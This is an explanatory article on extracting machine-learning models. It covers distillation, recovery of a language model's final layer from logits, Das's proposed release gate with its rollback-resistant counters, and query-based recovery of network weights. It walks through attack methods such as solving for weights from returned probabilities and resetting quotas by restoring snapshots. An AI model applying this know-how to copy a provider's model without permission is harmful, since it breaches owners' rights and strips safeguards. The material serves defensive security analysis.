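# The limits of protecting a model against extraction: ordinary outputs, side channels and information equivalence

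## What does it mean to extract a model?

Model extraction means obtaining a machine-learning model, part of it, or a working copy of its behaviour without the owner's permission. The simplest case is stealing a file. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as an architecture, which is the plan of the computation, and a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has both can run the model on suitable hardware. Many companies that sell access to such models keep the weights private and run the model on their own machines. Customers send it text through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Even then, an outsider may be able to obtain a few of the weights, or enough answers to train a second model that behaves like the original.

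### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The prompt is split into tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and produces a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In LLaMA, a hidden state has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

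One last matrix of weights turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Consecutive log-probabilities differ by exactly one, just as the logits do. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so a full list of log-probabilities reveals the logits except for one constant added to all of them.

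The serving software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024), this repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore computes a hundred million logits to give the customer a thousand-token answer.

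To avoid recomputing the whole text at every step, the system stores intermediate numbers in a key-value cache (KV cache). According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the computation needed for each step then grows in proportion to the text's length instead of with its square. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides the work into a prefilling phase, which builds the cache from the prompt, and a decoding phase, which extends it with each new token. The cache holds two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every past token at every layer, so it leaves a detailed record of the computation in memory.

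Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The same loop produces this reasoning token by token as ordinary text, but providers commonly withhold it or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls it protected reasoning and notes that it can contain information the final answer leaves out.

A single request produces much more than its answer. Ordinary output is the part that a provider intends any permitted user to see, and protected information is anything about the model under a stricter release rule. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a work-in-progress draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists weights, logits, log-probabilities, hidden states, cached state, diagnostic output and reasoning traces among the candidates for such a rule. The provider decides what to protect, and the choice varies. For example, the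 APIs that Carlini and colleagues studied returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens to ordinary customers.

### What an extractor may be after

The weight file is the most valuable thing an attacker can extract, because its holder can run the model without limits, inspect it and retrain it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot recover that file exactly. Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights and bias leading into a ReLU and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights. Many networks with different weights therefore behave identically, and queries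 can at most show that the model is one of them.

Jagielski and colleagues call an extraction functionally equivalent when the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Such a copy is as good as the original model file for nearly every purpose, but it is very hard to obtain.

An attacker may try to recover only some of the weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last matrix, which turns hidden states into logits, from models in commercial service. OpenAI approved the extraction from its models. A model that outputs 100,000 logits computes them from a hidden state with only a few thousand entries, so all its logit vectors lie in a space with no more dimensions than that. With enough of these vectors, an attacker can calculate the dimension of the space, which is the width of the model, and then the matrix itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The team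 recovered the matrices of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 US dollars. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) starts from the same method and looks for signs of structure one layer further down.

The extracted part was a small share of the model. In the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA, a matrix of 32,000 by 4,096 has about 131 million entries, just under 2 per cent of the total and too little to run a model. But the width is a clue to the model's total size, which providers often keep secret, and before this work it was not obvious that an outsider could recover any weights of a production language model.

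Most extractors want behaviour rather than particular numbers, and here Jagielski and colleagues draw a distinction on which much of the later literature rests. Let $O(x)$ be the original's answer to an input $x$, let $\hat{O}(x)$ be the copy's answer, and let $y$ be the correct one. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the two measures of success are

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)] \qquad \text{task accuracy} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = y]$$

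where the inputs come from some chosen range of cases. In the wording of *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), fidelity treats the original as the benchmark, while task accuracy goes by the true labels. Suppose the original gets 90 questions out of 100 right. A copy that repeats all its answers, mistakes included, has a fidelity of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90. A copy that gets 95 right is the better model, yet it must disagree with the original on at least five questions. (Usage varies. Carlini and colleagues reserve "fidelity" for agreement on all inputs, which is functional equivalence under another name.)

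Which measure matters depends on the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a product to use or sell cares about accuracy and has no reason to reproduce the original's errors. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this thief with an attacker doing reconnaissance, who needs a copy that makes the same errors as the original. This attacker uses the copy to prepare further attacks, such as finding inputs that will fool the original or testing whether a certain person's record was in its training data.

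The two aims also differ greatly in difficulty. In one of the paper's experiments, the original model classified house-number digits with 97.4 per cent accuracy after training on about 73,000 labelled images. The attacker had the same images without their labels, asked the original to label just 250 of them, and trained a copy that was 95.8 per cent accurate. Fidelity was harder to achieve. In a test on small pictures of clothing, copies trained on the original's own training images agreed with it on about 93.4 per cent of the test pictures. Matching the random choices made during the original's training raised agreement only to 93.7 per cent. Copies match the original less closely on inputs unlike the training data, and on pure noise agreement fell to between 59 and 66 per cent.

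Those percentages come from small image classifiers, so they are little guide to the fidelity a copied chatbot could reach. It is easy to check whether two models chose the same one of ten classes, but comparing paragraphs of text requires first deciding whether two differently worded answers count as the same. The definition in Jagielski and colleagues leaves the choice of similarity measure open.

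The word "extraction" has even wider uses. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also covers the recovery of training examples and valuable prompts, though recovering these does not yield the model.

### Teacher and student

The usual way to build a copy that is merely capable is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A firm that wants a small model for bookkeeping questions might write 50,000 such questions, send them to a large model, the teacher, and store the replies. It then trains the small model, the student, by adjusting its weights until the stored replies become likely responses to the stored questions. The firm never obtains the teacher's weights. The student learns bookkeeping but very little of what else the teacher could do. This selectivity is part of distillation's appeal. CNAS (2026), a think tank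 in Washington, notes that a developer can target particular skills through the choice and number of prompts.

The firm in this example sees only the words the teacher wrote. The probabilities would also have shown it how likely the alternatives were. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) measured the difference on a speech recogniser. Trained on 3 per cent of the data with the plain correct labels, the system classified 44.5 per cent of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. Training on the same data with a trained model's probabilities in place of the labels raised this to 57.0 per cent, close to the 58.9 per cent reached with the full data set. This is one reason to restrict access to full probabilities more strictly than access to text. However, the result concerns speech and a small amount of data, and a copier who can ask more questions may make up for some of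 the missing information.

Distillation is a legitimate technique that becomes extraction when it is done without permission. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some sell distillation tools to customers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls the practice an industry standard and its use on closed APIs a long-standing grey area. It also says that the Olmo models of the research institute Ai2 draw on a mix of open and closed teachers. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, describes the copying that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reported as a breach of contract, because it violates their terms of service. Such campaigns are hard to stop because the requests can look just like a paying customer's.

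### Why keep a model behind an interface?

Shevlane (2022) makes the fullest early case for the arrangement in *Structured Access*. He observes that a trained model is both information, in a file that people can read and copy, and a tool that does things. A developer who publishes the file gives away both, but one who keeps the file and lets others use the tool can decide who uses it and for what, watch how they use it, and withdraw it if it turns out to do harm. His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access through an API. He wanted both rules on use and barriers against altering or reproducing the model, because a user who can rebuild the system can run it without the rules.

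Shevlane thinks that withholding only part of the information works much less well, and he cites the chatbot DialoGPT as an example. Its developers at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

Structured access depends on letting people use a model without giving them the information needed to recreate it. Distillation undermines this separation because each use of the model yields a little data for training another.

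Providers fear copies partly because models are expensive to develop. Jagielski and colleagues mentioned a Google model that cost 61,000 dollars in hardware for each training run, a small sum by current standards, and added that finding the right design often costs more than the final training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that a competitor can acquire another laboratory's capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

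The other fear is that a copy will have the model's capabilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that a student may learn advanced coding while picking up little or none of its teacher's safety training. Filters and account checks are parts of the service, so no copy of the model contains them. Refusals are part of the model's behaviour, but the student's maker chooses which replies to train it on and can leave refusals out. OpenAI adds that harmless answers may be enough to do damage, because skill at ordinary programming and defensive security carries over to attack.

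These warnings come from companies with products to protect, and Anthropic's statement that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain" safeguards is a prediction. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict anything. This demand is fair, though it concerns the size of the danger more than its existence.

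### Where a gate stops

Das proposes a controlled release architecture as one answer to both fears. The system may compute protected information, but a release gate at the boundary lets it out only when someone has authorised that particular release. Das says such a gate would not prevent all extraction, and it has four limits. First, customers are meant to have the ordinary output, and the gate does not stop them from training a student model on it. Second, computation takes time, draws power and creates network traffic. An observer may learn from these unintended effects (a side channel), or a sender inside the system may deliberately use a path never meant for communication (a covert channel). Third, the release decision depends on hardware, software and keys, and an attacker who controls one of these enforcement components may be able to forge the decision or skip it. Fourth, protected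 information may get out in another form, if someone can feasibly compute it from a permitted output (information equivalence), or by another route, such as a debugging port that the gate does not cover.

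## How does a controlled release architecture work, and what does it promise?

The idea of guarding information with a single checkpoint dates back to at least the early 1970s, when the US Air Force paid for a study of how people with different security clearances could safely share a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and data. Whenever a program tries to read or change data, the monitor checks whether the program's user has permission and blocks the attempt if not.

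A reference monitor must meet three conditions. First, the system must invoke it on every access. A monitor that checks file requests but not direct disk reads protects nothing from a user who can read the disk. Second, it must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it restricts cannot change it. Third, it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because one mistake in it can undo the protection.

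Anderson's monitor decides whether a program may access the data. Das applies the same kind of check to what leaves the system, on the principle that "computation is not authority to release." A language model has to compute its logits to produce any text, so a provider cannot forbid that computation and can only control what is released.

Das lists eight security properties for such a system. One of them, that every exit must be subject to the same decision, matches Anderson's first condition. The second condition is mainly an assumption in Das's account, that the attacker does not control the gate. The third has no counterpart on the list. Das does want outsiders to be able to verify which gate software is running, but the right software can still contain mistakes. He notes that a gate closer to the physical exit generally leaves fewer components to trust, which partly meets Anderson's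 requirement that the mechanism be small.

### From computation to release

Suppose a customer asks for the log-probabilities behind an answer. The model computes them, and they stay inside a protected domain, meaning the machines and software that the provider trusts with such data. Das calls them a candidate release at this stage. The system attaches a description that lists which model produced them, who asked, what class of information they belong to, how much there is, where it is going and which policy applies. It also includes a number used only once and the current security epoch, which is a version number for the provider's permissions.

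The system then ties the description to the data. Das's reference implementation, a small program that demonstrates the design, does this with a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the input produces a different fingerprint. If $H$ is the hash function, the fingerprint of the candidate release is

$$d = H(\text{data}, \text{description})$$

In the next step, protected validation, the system compares the description with the provider's policy to determine whether this requester may receive this class of information from this model at this destination. It also checks that the epoch is current.

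If the policy sets a maximum, the system must then check how much the requester has already received. Let $N$ be the maximum, $n$ the amount used so far and $q$ the amount in the new request. The rule is

$$\text{if } n + q \le N, \text{ replace } n \text{ by } n + q; \text{ otherwise refuse}$$

The comparison and the update must happen as one indivisible step, and restoring an old copy of the software must not turn back the count. Das does not prescribe how to store the count, but he mentions hardware-isolated memory, encrypted storage tied to a device, and state held in an accelerator's firmware (the low-level software built into the chip that runs the model).

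Once it has reserved the amount, the system issues a release authority for this particular candidate. In the reference implementation this is a message authentication code, a fingerprint that nobody can produce without a secret key $k$:

$$a = \mathrm{MAC}_k(d, \text{reservation}, \text{destination}, \text{epoch}, \ldots)$$

Das calls such an authority "non-bearer". A bearer credential works for whoever holds it, like a banknote. This authority works only once, and only for the data and destination for which the system issued it, so an attacker gains nothing by copying it.

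The last step takes place at the release gate, which Das calls the "Finality Sink". The gate recomputes the fingerprint from the data it has received, verifies the authority, confirms that the reservation is still open and rereads the current epoch. It marks the authority as spent and releases the data only if every check passes. Das insists that the gate do all this itself, even after validation has approved the request, because an attacker may be able to substitute other data between approval and release.

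A provider advances the epoch when it changes its policy, replaces a model or recovers from a break-in, and all unused authorities from the old epoch should then lapse. A code review found that in the reference implementation, an authority issued in one epoch could remain valid after the system had moved to the next. Das changed the gate to look up the epoch again at the moment of release, and added a test in which an authority from epoch 7 must fail in epoch 8.

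Revocation cannot recall data that have already left. A long-running stream that checks the epoch only at its start could also continue after its permission is withdrawn, and Das sets no limit on how long.

To avoid slowing a service that produces many tokens a second, the provider can treat a whole response, a section of a stream or a batch of exported data as one release instead of running the gate on every token. Ordinary text can bypass the procedure. Slow steps, such as verifying the hardware and distributing keys, can happen when a machine joins the service and at intervals after that.

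Thousands of accelerators also don't have to share one counter. A provider could give 60 of a customer's 100 units to one group of machines and 40 to another, as long as nobody can use the same unit twice. A small drawback is that the first group may have to reject the customer's requests while the second still has units left.

### A partner with one hundred responses

Das illustrates the design with a partner company that is evaluating a provider's model. The company has a valid account and may query the model. For a limited task, it may also obtain up to 100 responses with detailed log-probabilities, which are worth rationing because a student model learns more from them than from text. The provider runs the model on confidential GPUs, processors that shield their work from the rest of the machine.

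The partner has received 99 such responses and asks for another. The model computes it, the checks pass, the protected count rises from 99 to 100, and the gate releases the numbers.

Then the partner sends request 101. The model may well compute log-probabilities for this request too, but the allowance is used up, so the system issues no authority to release them and they stay in the protected domain. The partner can still get ordinary answers, because the limit applies only to answers that include log-probabilities.

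An attacker might try to reset the count. Much commercial software runs in virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose complete state an operator can save as a snapshot and restore later. If someone restored a snapshot from when the partner had received only 20 responses, an ordinary counter inside the virtual machine would return to 20, and the partner could collect another 80. Repeating this would yield any number of responses. Das's design keeps the protected count outside the snapshot, so the count stays at 100 and the partner gets no more responses. The defence therefore depends on the provider storing the count where restoring a snapshot cannot change it.

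The attacker could instead record the authority for release 100 and present it again. The gate rejects it because the system has marked it as used. Attaching it to new log-probabilities fails both for that reason and because the new data have a different fingerprint.

Simultaneous requests can cause a subtler problem, even without an attacker. Suppose the limit is 100 responses and the count is 99 when two requests arrive together. A carelessly written program reads the count as 99 for both requests, allows both, and sets the count to 100 each time. The partner has then received 101 responses, but the count is 100. If the program checks and updates the count in a single step, it allows one request, raises the count to 100, and refuses the other.

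Das also considers a crash between reservation and release. When the system restarts, it may be unable to tell whether the data was released. Restoring the unit could then give the partner two responses for one unit, while not restoring it could leave the partner with none. The reference implementation marks the authority as used before it returns the data, so each unit produces at most one response and occasionally none. Das accepts this loss and leaves production systems to define their own recovery rules.

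The allowance creates a new weakness. If two teams share the 100 responses, one can use them all, carelessly or on purpose, and lock out the other. Das recommends separate budgets for this reason.

Throughout the example, he assumes that the log-probabilities have no way out except through the gate.

### How it differs from existing controls

Providers can already restrict access. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation, lists access controls and query limits among the safeguards. Das does not want to replace these, but he argues that each leaves part of the partner's case unsolved.

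A login verifies who is making a request. In the example, the partner is who it claims to be, so its login succeeds for request 101 just as it did for request 1. Permission to use the service does not determine how much protected information the partner may take away.

Rate limits and quotas come much closer to Das's design. An ordinary quota of 100 would also refuse request 101, and a competently written one would handle two simultaneous requests correctly, as Das's own code does with a standard database transaction. But if the quota's count sits in ordinary software, an attacker can reset it by restoring a snapshot, and a quota that covers only the public interface doesn't stop an administrator from copying the same numbers from memory. Das's design adds a count that survives restoration, an authority tied to specific data and a requirement to cover the other routes by which the numbers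 can leave.

Attestation provides signed evidence that a remote machine has the expected hardware and runs the expected software, which matters to a model owner who rents computers. The parties normally check this evidence when they set up a session. In the example, all 101 requests go to a genuine machine running the correct software, so attestation gives no reason to refuse the last one.

Das uses attestation in two ways. The result can be an input to validation, and the evidence can include facts about the gate, such as whether it is active, which policy it applies and whether its count resists rollback. Attestation cannot add a protection that the machine lacks, and Das warns against taking such statements at face value. A machine's report that all its exits are under control is credible only if it rests on measurements of the components that control them, including firmware and debugging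 settings.

The Attested Inference Receipt, a recent proposal, would produce a signed record of each completed run of a model, with fingerprints of the input and output and a sequence number. A gap in the numbers would alert an auditor that a receipt was missing. But the receipt would not prevent an improper release, because the customer gets the response whether or not the receipt exists. Even a complete, accurate record would not undo the release, since someone copying the model could still train on the log-probabilities they had stored, whatever an auditor later discovered.

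Das anticipates the reasonable objection that the whole proposal is just a quota with attestation attached, and offers tests that a design must pass to count as more than that. He calls a design that fails them "a policy gate in the ordinary sense". Nobody must be able to bypass the release decision through another interface. The count must control the release rather than just log it. The gate must enforce the authorisation at the exit itself, and nobody must be able to reuse an old authorisation by replay or rollback.

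These are good tests, but Das's own reference implementation does not pass them all. According to the description it produces of its security properties, it has neither rollback protection nor control over alternative exits. Its database survives a restart of the program but would not survive the restoration of a complete virtual machine, which is the attack in the example. Das discloses all this and presents the code as a demonstration of the logic. By his definition, the existing implementation is an ordinary policy gate, and the stronger version is still a design.

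### The standing of the proposal

*Beyond Attestation* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, wrote it for the IETF's remote attestation community. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, and IETF rules allow it to be cited only as work in progress. It defines no protocol or chip design. The latest known revision, 03, is dated 6 September 2026 and expires on 10 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Revision 02 is dated only six days earlier, so the text was still changing quickly.

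The reference implementation is a Python program that keeps its count in SQLite, a small database supplied with Python. Das produced it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and reports that it passes all 14 tests. These cover the cases in the partner example that software alone can handle, such as an exhausted allowance, a replayed authority and several requests competing for the last unit. They also check that the program refuses when the data is altered or the destination is changed.

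The tests ran on a virtual machine without a GPU or the confidential hardware that the full design would need. The program uses a fixed demonstration key, and no independent security firm has audited it. Das's code is an example of the first and weakest of the four deployment stages he sketches, a software gateway. The later stages would move enforcement into a trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area), then into an accelerator's firmware, and finally into dedicated circuits in future chips.

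Das also reports no measurements from a production service. The included benchmark times only Python and SQLite on one machine, and he tells providers to treat every question about delay and throughput as open until they have tested their own systems. His arguments that the gate need not slow a service down are plausible, particularly since ordinary text can bypass it, but nobody has yet shown whether they hold on a large cluster, where budgets must be divided among machines that fail and restart.

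Das also has a commercial interest in the idea. The draft's note on intellectual property lists seven published international patent applications related to his work and states that he intends to file a formal disclosure with the IETF later. This is at least partly out of date, because Das (2026), in *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction*, had already made one for the first revision on 31 August. That disclosure names one application, of about 8,598 pages, and notes that no patent office has granted its claims.

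He made another disclosure on the same day for a companion draft that applies the same architecture to OpenAI and Anthropic by name. That disclosure, *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-openai-anthropic-extraction* (2026), lists six of the seven applications.

Das offers licences in both disclosures on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, possibly for a fee. The offer covers only patent claims needed to implement a specification the IETF has adopted. The IETF has adopted none, so a provider that built the gate today could not rely on the offer. Das writes that recognition matters more to him than money. His patent interest is relevant to anyone deciding whether to build the gate, but it is not evidence against the design.

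### What it promises

The promise is narrow. If a provider has designated some information as protected, and every controlled route out depends on the gate's decision, then the information cannot leave by those routes without a valid and current authority. This is close to true by definition. The hard part is meeting the conditions, which Das mostly leaves to whoever builds the system.

Under the heading "Does This Prevent All Model Extraction?", he answers no. He lists the limits already described: ordinary outputs, side and covert channels, compromised enforcement components, and information equivalence across an interface that the gate does not control. If enforcement components are compromised, an attacker might label protected data as ordinary text or forge authorities with a stolen key. He also lists vulnerabilities in the implementation.

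The exception for ordinary outputs is large. Das acknowledges that known cases of distillation from leading models have mostly relied on ordinary text answers, which do not pass through the gate. He adds that a provider should not treat adopting his architecture as evidence that it has reduced the risk of extraction through ordinary queries. The architecture is meant for partners, evaluators and business customers with access to something richer than text. The gate could limit how much of that richer material they take away, and a provider would benefit even if none of its competitors adopted it.

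Das accepts that the provider's policy, not the mechanism, sets the boundary between ordinary and protected information. Log-probabilities that one company limits may therefore be ordinary output at another. A provider may also sell distillation as a service, in which case its policy permits the paying customer to receive what the gate would deny to others.

Moving the line requires changing the policy but not the gate. A provider could therefore operate the gate without error and still offer full log-probabilities to every customer as a product feature. Das takes no position on whether that would be wise.

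## When do a model's answers determine the model?

A release gate lets ordinary output through, so an outsider can keep whatever they compute from it. If the model is very simple, they can compute the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) on the services of Amazon and BigML, a smaller company that let customers train models and charge others for using them. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts.

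### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a common way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. With $d$ inputs, weights $w_1, \ldots, w_d$ and bias $\beta$, the probability is

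$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\cdots+w_dx_d+\beta)}}$$

Anyone who knows $p$ can undo the squeezing by computing the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+\cdots+w_dx_d+\beta$$

The attacker chose the inputs and has received $p$, so only the weights and the bias are unknown. Each answer gives a linear equation in these $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable answers are enough to find them all.

Take a model with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5. The attacker, who knows none of these numbers, sends three queries:

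| Input | Answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first row gives the bias, because both inputs are zero. Subtracting the bias from the answer in the second row gives the first weight, 2, and subtracting it from the answer in the third row gives the second weight, −1. The attacker can now compute the model's answer to any input without querying it again.

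The inputs must not all lie on one line. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal only that the two weights add up to 1. The precision of the answers also matters. Answers with three decimals give −0.996 for the second weight. If the service rounded to one decimal, the attacker would get 1.79 and −0.81 for the two weights. The services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned high-precision values.

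On public data sets with two possible outcomes, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand predictions, each theft would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not on the amount of training data.

With more than two outcomes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to search for a solution numerically, much as in training. For a model with five outcomes and 530 unknown numbers, 530 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on all tested inputs. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, one query per unknown gave 98.7 per cent agreement on test data, and five queries per unknown gave 99.96 per cent. The search can also produce a network that fits the answers well but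 is not the original.

Decision trees sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, so they have no such formula to solve. But the services attached a confidence value to each end point of the tree, and Tramèr and colleagues used these values to tell the end points apart. They could then find the tests by changing one input at a time and watching for a new value. Extracting a credit-scoring tree on BigML took 1,150 queries.

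The obvious countermeasure is to return only the predicted outcome, or label, and withhold the probability. In the example, the attacker then learns only which side of the line $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 = 0$ an input is on. Repeated queries can locate that line, but multiplying all three numbers by ten would not change any label, so labels alone cannot reveal the scale. Tramèr and colleagues still obtained copies that matched several kinds of model on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

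### Finding the bends in a network

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem of recovering a neural network's weights from its answers to work by Baum in 1991. The most successful attacks exploit the ReLU, the unit that turns negative numbers into zero. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces, which bends wherever a unit switches on or off.

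A network with a single hidden unit shows why the bends are useful. Let its output be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$$

The output is constant on one side of the line where the bracket equals zero. On the other side, it rises by 6 for each unit increase in $x_1$ and falls by 3 for each unit increase in $x_2$. An attacker can measure both slopes with pairs of nearby queries. Their ratio, 6 to −3, equals the ratio of the hidden weights, 2 to −1, and the position of the line gives the bias on the same scale. The attacker can't determine that scale, but it makes no difference to the network's output.

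In a larger network, every slope mixes the effects of many units. But crossing one boundary normally switches only one of them on or off, so the change in slope comes from that unit alone. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) builds a complete attack on this fact. The attack follows a line between two inputs and measures the slope at each end. If the slopes differ, it computes where two straight pieces with these slopes would meet and queries the model there. An output that matches the predicted value indicates a single boundary. Otherwise there are more, and the attack searches shorter stretches of the line.

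The changes in slope at a boundary give the unit's weights up to a common factor and sign. The sign must be found separately. Because $\max(0,z) = z + \max(0,-z)$, negating a unit's weights and bias leaves the bend unchanged and alters only the linear part, which the other units also affect. Once the attacker knows the whole first layer, including the signs, they can calculate its outputs, treat them as inputs to the second layer, and repeat the process.

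Each further layer is harder to recover because the attacker cannot set the outputs of a hidden layer directly, and a unit that is off at some input reveals nothing there about the weights leading out of it. The attack therefore has to combine partial results from many points. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative number through instead of setting it to zero. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 units with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. This suggests that ReLU's zeros conceal a lot about the weights, although an outsider could not have run the experiment, since the method had access to hidden values and even to the true weights.

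Computers round their results, so even an excellent copy will differ slightly from the original. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore count a copy $g$ as $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent to a model $f$ if

$$\Pr\left[\,|f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

for inputs $x$ from a chosen set. Their largest target recognised handwritten digits and had about 100,000 weights. The attack took roughly three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003, on any input. To establish that limit, the researchers compared the stolen weights with the real ones, which a thief could not do.

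They also made assumptions that favor the attacker, who knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and receives the raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. They conceded that adding noise, returning only labels or detecting the attack would easily defeat it.

### Deeper networks and fewer assumptions

The sign step was the first bottleneck. The 2020 attack might have to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is about a million for 20 units and more than $10^{77}$ for 256. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with a method whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size. The paper tested the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. The method got only three signs wrong in the seventh hidden layer.

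That experiment assumed the weights were already known except for their signs. *Beyond Slow Signs* later found that recovering the weights without their signs was the real obstacle in deep networks, and neither its own attack nor the one from 2020 got past the third layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, traced this failure to two causes. In deeper layers, the attack often had too few independent equations, and it confused boundaries from later layers with those of the layer it was working on.

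With both problems reduced, they ran what they describe as the first polynomial-time attack from queries to a finished copy. On networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, it recovered almost all the weights, and the copies had a relative error of at most 0.036 per cent on 73 per cent of the input space. This was a large gain in depth, but the layers were very narrow and the copies were less exact than those made of shallow networks in 2020.

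In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement that the attacker know the architecture. Their attack guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, then three, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end with a zero for each unit that doesn't exist. In one network, the relevant measurement fell by about seven orders of magnitude once the guess exceeded the true number of units.

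The researchers recovered the architecture of every network they tested, though on three of them they gave one of their two methods the correct signs. With the faster method, the attack on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units took about 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes. A provider should therefore not count on a secret architecture to protect a small ReLU network.

The attacks in this table all used numerical outputs:

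| Source | Model | Learned numbers | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Logistic regression, 112 inputs | 113 | 113 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | One hidden layer of 20 units | 2,225 | 11,125 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Two hidden layers of 40 and 20 units | about 4,000 | about 370,000 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | One hidden layer of 128 units | about 100,000 | about 3 million |
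| Shen and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 64 units, architecture unknown | about 55,000 | about 8.4 million |

It is less clear whether an attacker can extract a model exactly from labels alone with a practical number of queries and running time. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) describes an attack by Chen and colleagues that needs a manageable number of label queries but has a running time that grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claimed to avoid this exponential growth, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines whether that claim holds. More recently, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) aims to carry out the whole extraction, from labels to a copy of the model. Liu and colleagues point out that deep networks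 cause difficulties even for an attacker who sees full numerical outputs, and that label-only attacks face the same difficulties.

### Perfectly guarded code

All these procedures use only inputs and answers, so they work equally well if the weights are in encrypted memory, in a locked building or in a program that nobody can read. An interface that answers every query correctly therefore exposes whatever someone can feasibly infer by querying it.

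This applies even to secure inference, a family of cryptographic methods that let a customer get a model's answer without showing the provider the question or seeing the weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov note that the field often assumed that answers reveal little about the model, and their attack contradicts this. A limit on the number of queries also fails to protect the model if it is too high. Das describes extraction risk as cumulative, since a single privileged output reveals little but thousands or millions add up to a valuable collection. However, three outputs were enough to determine the logistic regression above.

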